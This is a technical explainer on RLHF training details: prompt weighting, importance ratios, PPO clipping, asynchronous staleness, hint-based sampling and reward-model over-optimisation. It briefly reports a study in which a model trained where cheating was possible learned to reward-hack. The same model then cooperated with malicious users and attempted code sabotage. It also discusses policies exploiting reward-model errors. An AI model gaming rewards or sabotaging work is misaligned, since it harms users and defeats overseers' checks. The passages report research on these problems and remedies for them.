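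When the policy can't answer every prompt correctly, the function applied to the success rate can change the result. In the example where A needs short responses and B needs long ones, the arcsine and the log-odds give q = 1, as the basic objective does. The logarithm gives q = 0.75, because log p falls without limit as the success rate on B approaches zero. The average reward drops from 0.75 to 0.625, but B's users get a good response a quarter of the time instead of never. So whether the weighting is a bias depends on whether the developer wants the highest average reward or wants to avoid failing completely on some prompts.

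*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates how much the division matters on Big-Math, a realistic set of problems. Assuming very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the figures were 14.3% and 17.0%, because many groups from these extreme problems produce no gradient. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems was 0.88 without the division and 0.99 with it. The simulation gave each of its 6,000 problems a separate logit, as in the running example, so progress on one problem could not affect another.

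### More responses for hard prompts

Another way to weight prompts is to vary how many responses each one gets. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, propose giving a prompt a number of responses proportional to 1/p. In the example, A would get 16 responses for every 8 to B. If every response counts equally in the update, a prompt's gradient ∇p is multiplied by 1/p, and

∇p / p = ∇log p

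so the allocation maximises the average of log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the parallel with supervised learning, which also maximises the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer.

If prompts get different numbers of responses, the effect on the objective depends on how the software averages. If it first averages over the responses to each prompt, every prompt has the same weight, and extra responses only reduce noise. Xiong and colleagues calculate the least noisy allocation for this case. Under the basic objective, most responses should go to prompts with success rates near 0.5. Under the log objective, the number of responses should be proportional to √((1 − p)/p), where p is the prompt's success rate. This is 1.22 for A and 0.5 for B.

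The success rate is unknown in advance, and a few trial responses to a hard prompt would often contain no success at all. Xiong and colleagues tested two ways around this:

- **Estimation.** The software estimates p from earlier training, allocates responses in proportion to 1/√p and multiplies the advantages by another 1/√p. Using 1/p for the allocation alone spent too many responses on the hardest prompts, and the average reward over all generated responses eventually fell.
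- **Sequential sampling.** The policy keeps generating responses until it has enough correct ones. Collecting K correct responses takes K/p attempts on average, which gives the desired allocation without an estimate of p. A balanced version also waits for enough incorrect responses.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 600 steps. The score is a weighted average over four sets of mathematics problems.

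| Method | Responses generated per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 45.3 |
| GRPO | 8 | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.3 |
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | Varies | 45.9 |
| Estimation | About 8 on average | 46.5 |
| Sequential, correct responses only | Up to 32 | 46.1 |
| Sequential, balanced | Up to 32 | 47.6 |

The balanced version did slightly better than GRPO with 16 responses, although it trained on only 4 of the responses it generated for each prompt. But each step took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with 4 responses, and 1.6 times as long for the 7-billion-parameter model. The runs had equal numbers of steps, so the scores don't show which method would be best for the same training time.

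The balanced version's success is also only weak evidence for the log objective, because this version changes the average update by picking equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses where it can. For B, with the success rate as the baseline, the average update to the logit before any further weighting would be 0.34 instead of 0.16. Having both kinds of response in nearly every group may explain the improvement better than the extra weight on hard prompts. The version that waited only for correct responses is closer to the 1/p rule, but it only matched GRPO with 8 responses.

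### Predicting useful prompts

Dynamic sampling identifies a useless prompt only after the policy has answered it. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict beforehand which prompts will be useless. A small separate model predicts the policy's current success rate on each prompt from a numerical representation of the prompt's text and a summary of the rewards so far. The software then assembles a batch of prompts of intermediate predicted difficulty, while also favouring variety.

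Earlier predictors kept a separate record for each prompt, which went out of date between uses of that prompt. The new model shares information across prompts, so rewards on some geometry problems can update its prediction for one that the policy has never tried. Qu and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on the full history is at least as accurate as the best one based on a single prompt's history, though the small model only approximates the best full-history predictor.

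In tests on mathematics and logic, the method matched or beat selecting prompts based on trial responses, while generating up to 69% fewer responses. Training was up to twice as fast as with randomly drawn prompts.

Choosing prompts by predicted difficulty can change the objective more than dynamic sampling does. If the software always chose the prompt with a success rate closest to 0.5, it would always choose A. B's gradient would then be zero instead of the 0.04 that the basic policy gradient gives it. The variety term makes this outcome less likely.

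### Does filtering change what the policy learns?

Dynamic sampling changes the mix of prompts in the batch but not the expected direction of the update. Groups whose responses all get the same reward contribute nothing to the update, so removing them doesn't change the sum. Refilling the batch with new draws from D scales every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor, one divided by the fraction of groups kept.

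In the running example, 94.5% of groups pass the filter. The expected gradients rise from 0.18 to 0.190 and from 0.04 to 0.042, and their ratio is still 4.5. B appears less often in the batch, but its remaining groups give larger updates on average, which exactly offsets the lower frequency. By this argument, filtering reduces noise and makes each step larger without changing the objective. The training curves in *DAPO* are consistent with this, since the run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance in fewer steps.

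*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that correct responses in the surviving groups get too little credit on hard prompts and too much on easy ones. Suppose the policy generates eight responses to a prompt it solves 5% of the time. Measured against the policy's true success rate, a correct response has an advantage of 0.95, but the average in surviving groups is 0.83. On a prompt the policy solves 95% of the time, a correct response should have an advantage of 0.05 but gets about 0.15 on average. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

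This bias cancels out in the expected update. If the average includes silent groups, whose advantages are zero, the two figures become 0.83 and 0.044. Both are 7/8 of the true advantage, a constant factor that arises because the group average includes the response's own reward. The bias matters if the software treats surviving groups as a fair sample, for example by generating new responses to the same prompt until their rewards differ. With groups of eight, this resampling would triple the weight of a prompt solved 5% of the time but leave prompt A's weight almost unchanged.

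The argument also fails if the loss contains other terms. A separate KL penalty applies to every response, including those in silent groups, so dropping these groups removes the penalty's restraint on the policy for prompts it has already mastered. *DAPO* avoids this problem by using no KL penalty.

Xiong and colleagues argue that dynamic sampling changes what the policy learns, because it concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty. They grouped 5,000 prompts from a difficult training set by how often the original model solved them, and measured success rates for each group.

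| Prompts, by original success rate | Number | Original model | GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Balanced sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Up to 20% | 3,082 | 8.9 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 48.3 |
| 20% to 50% | 870 | 29.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Over 50% | 63 | 61.5 | 68.7 | 55.8 | 71.5 |

On the easiest prompts, dynamic sampling left the model worse than before training. Xiong and colleagues suggest this happens because the filter discards easy prompts. But GRPO also gets no gradient from the groups that the filter discards, so interference from the additional updates on other prompts seems a more likely cause. There were only 63 easy prompts, too few to be confident of the drop. On the hard prompts that the filter often discards, dynamic sampling did as well as GRPO.

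*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy stopped improving after about step 75 with dynamic sampling, while a run without it did better. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only the bad ones. But the rule in *DAPO* keeps or drops each prompt's whole group of responses, so either the implementation was different or the explanation is wrong.

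Filtering prompts permanently before training has a clearer effect, because it sets D(x) to zero for every prompt removed. In their main experiments, Xiong and colleagues removed prompts that the original model solved in none of 16 attempts or in more than six. This filter would almost certainly remove B and would have a nearly 50% chance of removing A. When they kept only prompts solved once or twice in 16 attempts, the test score after GRPO fell from 45.3 to 41.9. Adding dynamic sampling to GRPO had changed the score by only 0.6. The harder set probably also had fewer prompts, which could account for part of the fall.

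Dropping groups of responses that give no training signal appears mainly to make better use of each update, while choosing the prompts beforehand changes what the model learns.

### Prompts unlike those in the dataset

Prompts with D(x) = 0 don't contribute to the objective. Training still changes a language model's responses to them, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, but training doesn't use the reward to evaluate whether those changes are good.

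Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow some instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although such prompts were rare in its training data. It also sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. They observed this in individual examples and did not test it systematically. By contrast, the single-puzzle runs in the previous section did not improve performance on other types of puzzle.

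Even the text around a question can affect how often a model answers it correctly. In the study that introduced Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same math problems in different templates before any reinforcement learning. Its average score was 38.2 with the bare question, 26.5 with the template made for Qwen's math models, and 0.0 with the DeepSeek-R1 template, which asks for the reasoning and the answer between special markers. The template is part of x, so changing it changes D and the success rates that all the weights above depend on.

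The choice of prompts can affect a model's safety. In an experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations the training had not covered, including cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code.

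The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions with software tools. A developer who tests only on prompts similar to the training prompts can therefore miss such problems. Using a wider variety of RLHF prompts was one of the remedies that worked. The experiment doesn't measure how often these problems arise in practice, because the researchers deliberately supplied the information about cheating.

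There is less research on choosing prompts for this purpose than on choosing them for efficiency. Song's survey divides the creation of alignment data into generating responses, judging them and turning the judgments into a training signal. It lists prompt-level alignment as an open problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* also leaves open whether giving the hardest math prompts extra weight helps a model with problems outside the difficulty range it trained on.

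## What if the responses do not come from the current policy?

The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses. A new batch meets that condition for only one update, because the update changes the policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, with one update per pass, so three out of four updates used responses from a slightly older policy. InstructGPT's training made eight updates per batch, and only the first used responses entirely from the current policy.

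Reusing a batch of responses saves generation time but creates a mismatch between the policy that generated them and the policy being trained. Mismatches also arise when generation runs in parallel with training, when two programs calculate different probabilities for the same model, and when sampling settings alter the distribution. A dataset of responses fixed before training is the extreme case.

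### The importance ratio

Let π_old be the policy that wrote the responses. For any one prompt,

Σᵧ π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) = Σᵧ π_old(y|x) × [π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] × r(x, y)

because π_old cancels on the right. The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's responses, with each reward multiplied by the importance ratio, w(x, y) = π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x). Differentiating gives

∇J(θ) = E[w(x, y) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π_old(·|x)

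The prompt distribution doesn't appear in the ratio, since D(x) is the same for both policies.

In the running example, suppose the policy generated a batch when its probability of a good response to A was 0.4, and updates have since raised that probability to 0.6. Good responses have a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and bad ones 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. The batch's average reward on A is 0.4, and weighting by the ratios changes it to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, the current policy's average. The ratios also correct the gradient for A's logit from 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.12 to 0.18.

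With old responses, subtracting a baseline also changes the expected update. It normally doesn't, because ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Over the old responses to A, it averages 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.2. Even if every response received the same positive reward, an uncorrected update would move the policy back towards the one that generated the batch.

The correction is exact only if the old policy could have produced every response the current policy can produce. It also becomes very noisy for long responses, because the ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. For a 500-token response, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 if every token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.007 if every token has become 1% less likely.

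Suppose one response in a batch of 100 has a ratio of 145 and the others have a ratio of 1. That response carries 59% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 2.8, so the batch is about as informative as three equally weighted responses.

Token ratios usually fall on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel when multiplied. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, most 500-token responses would have ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. For a response of 10,000 tokens, which is common in reasoning models, the corresponding range would be 0.37 to 2.7.

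### How PPO limits the ratio

PPO avoids the long product by giving each token its own ratio, ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. With Â for the token's advantage, it maximises

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

where ε is a small number such as 0.2. The calculation has five steps:

1. The software stores each token's probability under the policy that wrote the batch.
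2. Before each update, it calculates the token's current probability and divides it by the stored one to get ρ.
3. It multiplies ρ by the advantage.
4. It limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, here 0.8 to 1.2, and multiplies the limited value by the advantage as well.
5. It takes the smaller of the two products and follows its gradient.

If the limited product is smaller, it is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. A token with a positive advantage therefore stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping still allows updates that reverse a move in the wrong direction. For example, a token with a negative advantage that has become three times as likely still contributes, with three times its original weight.

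If each response to A is a single token, with the earlier advantages of 0.6 for a good response and −0.4 for a bad one, good responses stop contributing to the update when their probability reaches 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. Bad responses stop contributing when theirs falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which puts the probability of a good response at 0.52. Further passes over the batch can't push that probability much beyond 0.52, although the last step can overshoot and updates for other prompts can still move it.

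Clipping biases the gradient. When the probability of a good response is 0.50, the correct gradient for A's logit is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. At that point, only the bad responses still contribute to the clipped gradient, so it is 0.075, which has the right sign but is less than half the correct size.

Using separate token ratios adds another bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a token's ratio corrects for the change in that token's probability given its prefix, but not for the change in how often the prefix occurs. In the three-token response from the second section, raising the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the prefix 1.6 times as common. An exact correction would multiply the later tokens' weights by 1.6, but their ratios don't include this factor. PPO has both biases by design, to keep a few responses with extreme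 ratios from dominating the update.

### Generation that runs ahead of training

In synchronous training, the policy can't change until the slowest response in the batch has finished. Asynchronous systems avoid this wait by generating responses on some processors while others update the policy. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which each worker draws a prompt from D, generates a group of responses with its current copy of the policy, and puts the scored group in a shared buffer. Because groups take different amounts of time to finish, one training batch can contain responses from several versions of the policy.

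A response's staleness is the number of updates between the policy that wrote it and the policy that trains on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates staleness that builds up during generation from staleness that builds up while a finished response waits. Suppose version 10 of the policy writes the first half of a response, and version 12, which is still the latest when the response is finished, writes the rest. If version 15 trains on the response, its average staleness is 4 updates, 1 from generation and 3 from waiting. Because no single policy wrote the response, the software has to store each token's probability when it generates the token.

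Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with different limits on how many updates old a response could be. Higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight. Their method, PACE, discards some finished responses when too many are waiting. In the same amount of time, it reached an average accuracy on six benchmarks 18.7% higher than asynchronous training without discarding any. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

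Discarding responses can create a bias that importance ratios don't fix. Long responses, which are common for hard problems, take longer to generate and so tend to be older. A filter based only on age would favour short responses and easy prompts. PACE therefore gives less weight to staleness that builds up during generation when the policy's probabilities for the text have hardly changed. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* warns of the same bias in systems that drop late responses.

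### How much staleness training tolerates

How far the policy has moved depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates, because a higher learning rate makes each update larger. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained two small Llama models on mathematics and copied the new weights to the generating software every 8, 16 or 32 updates. With an interval of 32, a response could come from weights up to 31 updates old. They used ordinary GRPO with PPO's clipping and no further correction for staleness.

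| Updates between copies | Highest learning rate that stayed stable | Lowest learning rate that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ (larger model only) | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halved the highest stable learning rate among those tested. In the main set of runs, training stayed stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. When it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, training collapsed, meaning that reward fell suddenly and severely.

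A run can improve for a long time before it collapses. A run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ collapsed after 32 updates, and one with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and an interval of 32 collapsed after 320. A developer who stopped the second run after 200 updates would have judged it stable. The larger Llama model, with the same interval and slightly lower learning rates, stayed stable for about 1,400 updates.

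The researchers ran most settings only once and could date a collapse only to the nearest copy of the weights. The exact limits also depend on the model and training setup. At the same learning rates, for example, Qwen3-8B lasted twice as many updates before collapsing as the Llama models did.

Li, Ling and colleagues describe two recent systems that limit staleness in different ways. AReaL restricts how far generation can run ahead of training, while DORA keeps a fixed window of policy versions. DORA moves the window forward only after the trainer has received every response from the oldest version, so slow responses are still used. Together, these results suggest that models can learn from responses that are eight or even about 30 updates old if the learning rate is low enough.

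### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even with identical weights, the program that generates responses and the program that trains on them can compute different probabilities for the same response. Generation software such as vLLM uses calculations designed for speed, which differ from those in training software. Because computers round numbers, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

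*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures how much the two programs' token probabilities differ. The average difference was small, but the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1, which means one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, the most likely next word was different in the two programs.

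To isolate the effect, the researchers built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using REINFORCE with one update per batch. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on competition mathematics fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the score to 0.534.

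In GRPO, the software can get the old probabilities for PPO's ratio in two ways, and neither solved the problem. The trainer can recalculate them, but the ratio then leaves out the difference between the trainer's and the generator's probabilities. In a run with a smaller Qwen3 model, the reward eventually dropped to almost zero with this method. Using the generator's own probabilities gives the ratio the right denominator, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

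The update still changes the trainer's probabilities, and the generator's probabilities may not change in the same way. In a separate test on the first ten steps of training with the generator's probabilities, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction from the sign of their advantage.

The best correction multiplied each token's loss by the ratio of the trainer's old probability to the generator's, up to a limit, and discarded whole responses where these probabilities differed too much. This came close to the VeXact run. But it throws away usable responses, and without an exact reference such as VeXact, developers must choose its thresholds largely by trial and error.

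### Staleness and numerical error need different corrections

In an asynchronous system, both problems affect the same token. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate them by asking the trainer for the token's probability at the generator's older weights. Suppose the generator gave a token probability 0.30, the trainer gives it 0.27 at the same weights, and the updated policy gives it 0.36. The total ratio is

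0.36/0.30 = (0.36/0.27) × (0.27/0.30) ≈ 1.33 × 0.9 = 1.2

The first factor comes from the policy's updates and the second from numerical differences.

One experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps with two faulty generators. One stored its weights at low precision, and the other kept the initial weights throughout. The table gives accuracy on new puzzles, which was 8.2% before training.

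| Correction | Low precision | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance ratio, capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Accurate, up-to-date generator | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Score centering addresses the faulty baseline described above. For each prefix, it subtracts the average of ∇log π_θ under the generator's distribution, so a constant reward again has no effect. This was enough for the low-precision generator, whose error stayed roughly constant. Staleness was harder to correct because each biased update moved the policy further from the generator, which made the next update more biased.

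Importance ratios corrected for staleness only for a while. On Qwen3-1.7B, training began to depart from the on-policy runs at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore copy the current weights to the generator when the effective sample size falls below this threshold. The runs were short and the test had only 64 puzzles, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 46.5 and 12.2 for score centering is large.

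Numerical error that barely changes in 40 steps could still grow over hundreds. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch grows as training changes the model and its gradients become noisier. The paper proposes reducing the learning rate when the average response length surges, which it treats as an early sign of instability. In its experiments, this worked better than importance sampling with a constant learning rate.

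### Temperature and top-p

Sampling settings can create a much larger mismatch than rounding does. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. If each response in the running example is a single token, a temperature of 0.7 changes the probability of a good response from 0.40 to 0.36 for A and from 0.80 to 0.88 for B. Calculating the gradient as if T were 1 would treat these samples as coming from the wrong policy.

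Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in their text-continuation tasks but avoided this problem by treating the sharpened distribution as the policy in both sampling and training.

Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, the sampler drops the fourth and divides the others by 0.95. If it removes just 1% of the probability at each step but reports the original probabilities, the reported probability of a 500-token response is too small by a factor of about 150.

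Li, Zhou and Lan recommend that the generator return the probabilities it actually sampled from. The ratios are then correct for the tokens that remain, but no ratio can restore the ones that top-p removed. Their experiments avoided the problem by using a temperature of 1 and no top-p, so they didn't measure how much damage it does. They also recommend passing the tokens to the trainer instead of the text, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence.

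### Sampling and updating under different prompts

Some methods change the sampling distribution on purpose, usually to get good responses to prompts that the policy nearly always fails. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) presents Guide, which adds a hint to a prompt only after every attempt without one has failed. The update then treats the hinted responses as answers to the prompt without the hint. Its importance ratio divides the response's probability under the current policy without the hint by its probability under the old policy with the hint. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) uses the same denominator.

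Correcting with a probability ratio for the whole response gives an estimate of the gradient of the expected reward on the plain prompt. Suppose a good response to A has probability 0.01, and a hint raises it to 0.5. The ratio for a good response is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the average gradient for A's logit is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 0.007, the same as the ordinary policy gradient. With an exact correction, sampling with the hint makes the estimate less noisy, because good responses appear far more often, but it doesn't increase the average update.

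Guide uses clipped token ratios and further adjusts the weights, so it only approximates that gradient. Nath and colleagues report that it improves on ordinary GRPO by up to 4% on average across mathematics benchmarks.

Leaving out the ratio gives a much larger update, 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.37 in the example. Updating without the ratio is the simplest form of recontextualization, in which the policy answers one version of a prompt and is trained as if it had answered another. Safety researchers proposed it in 2025 for rewards that can favour cheating. The sampling prompt discourages cheating, while the training prompt permits it or doesn't mention it. Few sampled responses involve cheating, so the reward has little cheating to reinforce, and the policy is meant to learn to behave well without the instruction.

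With x′ for the sampling prompt, the average update is

Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π_θ(y|x′) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

This is the SFT gradient on responses to x′, weighted by reward. In general, it isn't the gradient of the expected reward under either prompt. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to dropping a hint before the update and say that doing so makes training less stable when successes are rare.

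In their own method, SAGE, the policy writes itself a hint from a reference solution when all attempts at a problem fail, then tries again. The hint stays in the prompt both for sampling responses and for computing the gradient, so the gradient is on-policy for the expected reward on prompts with hints. Any improvement on prompts without hints has to come from the parameters that the two kinds of prompt share. In tests without hints, SAGE beat GRPO by an average of 1.2 to 2.0 points across six benchmarks, depending on the model.

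In *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model helps only after the policy gives a wrong answer. The teacher explains the error, and the policy tries again with its first answer and the explanation in its context. The update covers only the policy's own tokens, each in the context in which the policy wrote it. The expectation is therefore over whole conversations with the teacher, not over unaided answers to prompts from D.

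The policy could do well under that expectation by relying on help, so the reward for a correct answer is lower after an explanation. If 40 of 100 first answers are correct, a correct second answer gets 0.4, the average reward so far, instead of 1. Each attempt also gets credit only for its own reward. The exact gradient of the total reward would give a wrong first answer credit for a later success, which could reinforce the mistake.

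Liu, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on science questions. Average accuracy was 73.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 76.2% with SocraticPO and a larger teacher. When correct answers earned full reward even after help, accuracy was only 70.6%. Early in training, the policy improved faster at answering with help, but much of that improvement did not carry over to answering alone.

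## What if the policy affects later prompts or the reward model's accuracy?

A fixed reward model can become less accurate as the policy's responses change. In a conversation, a task with tools, or a live product, those responses can also influence which prompts come next.

### Fresh labels for a changing policy

The reward model is trained on comparisons of responses from an earlier policy, but it then scores responses from a policy that moves away from the earlier one with every update. Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this mismatch matters by collecting labels in two ways. In the offline runs, labelers compared only the original model's responses. In the online runs, they also compared the current policy's responses throughout training, and the researchers regularly retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

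For summarisation, the online and offline runs each used 60,000 labels. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, people preferred the online policy's summaries in 71% of comparisons according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. The offline policy's TL;DR summaries were also often inaccurate. On news articles, people preferred the online policy's summaries 65% of the time. On the simpler style tasks, with 5,000 labels, the online policy won 50% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 52% for vivid description, so fresh labels made no clear difference.

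The summarisation results are noisy. In the same set of comparisons, a TL;DR policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more labels should help. The online runs were also hard to manage, because a fault in labelling, reward-model training or reinforcement learning stopped the other two as well, and the researchers often discovered careless labelling only after a run had finished. They recommended working in batches instead: train a policy against a frozen reward model, collect labels on its responses, and repeat.

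### How over-optimisation happens

Suppose the original policy in the running example can also give prompt A a third kind of response that is long and impressive but empty. It writes these padded responses only 0.1% of the time. People would give them a reward of 0, but 1,000 labelled pairs of responses to A would include only about two. So the reward model has learned little about them and wrongly gives them a reward of 3. The table shows the best policy under the KL-penalised objective for three strengths of the penalty.

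| Policy | Good | Bad | Padded | Average score from the reward model | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.400 | 0.599 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.88 | 2.75 | 0.12 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the reward model's average score keeps rising, but the true reward rises at first and then falls below its starting value.

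Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the labelers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised policies against them, and tracked the gold reward as the policies moved away from their starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

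R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, for example, the gold reward peaks at about 0.74 when the KL divergence is about 55, and is back to zero when it reaches about 400.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the scores. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the score is real. This noise slows progress but can't make the true reward fall. They think the fall comes mainly from the second kind, which occurs on responses outside the reward model's training range. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

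More labeled comparisons reduced the problem. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one, but a single pass over four times as many gave a substantially better result. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

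s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit grows very slowly with M, because each further improvement requires finding a rarer response. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the labels by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to let the policy move. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit, and it risks over-optimisation.

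They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than for this exact formula. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and the smallest dataset had only two prompts, so part of the gain probably came from the greater variety of prompts.

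Aouad and colleagues selected the best of up to 8,192 responses from the original model, or reweighted those responses, instead of running reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy for the same gain, so the KL values from Aouad and colleagues don't apply directly to RLHF.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty keeps the policy's responses closer to those the labelers saw. According to Kang, if all rewards lie between −B and B, the best penalised policy gives every response a probability within a factor of e^(2B/β) of the reference model's, where β is the strength of the penalty. With B = 1 and β = 1, no response can become more than about 7.4 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 485 million, so the limit allows almost any shift.

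The penalty depends only on how much a response's probability has changed, so it penalizes real improvements as much as changes that exploit errors in the reward model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop changing sooner, as early stopping would have. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds that the penalty leaves the policy less room to explore.

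### What new labels can and cannot repair

New labels can correct the reward model's errors that the policy has learned to exploit. In the example, only 0.08% of response pairs from the original policy contain one good and one padded response, compared with about 21% of pairs from the over-optimised policy with β = 0.25. Labelers comparing pairs from the over-optimised policy would therefore soon show that the padded responses are worse.

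Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated labelling. If k rounds of labelling divide the distance d into equal steps, the final reward rises by b × d × log k. With the numbers above and d ≈ 7.4, four rounds would raise it from 0.74 to about 1.76. Under the formula, each extra round adds less, and extra rounds don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random noise. The estimate assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy and that a and b stay constant.

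Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and PPO then trained a policy on the new reward model.

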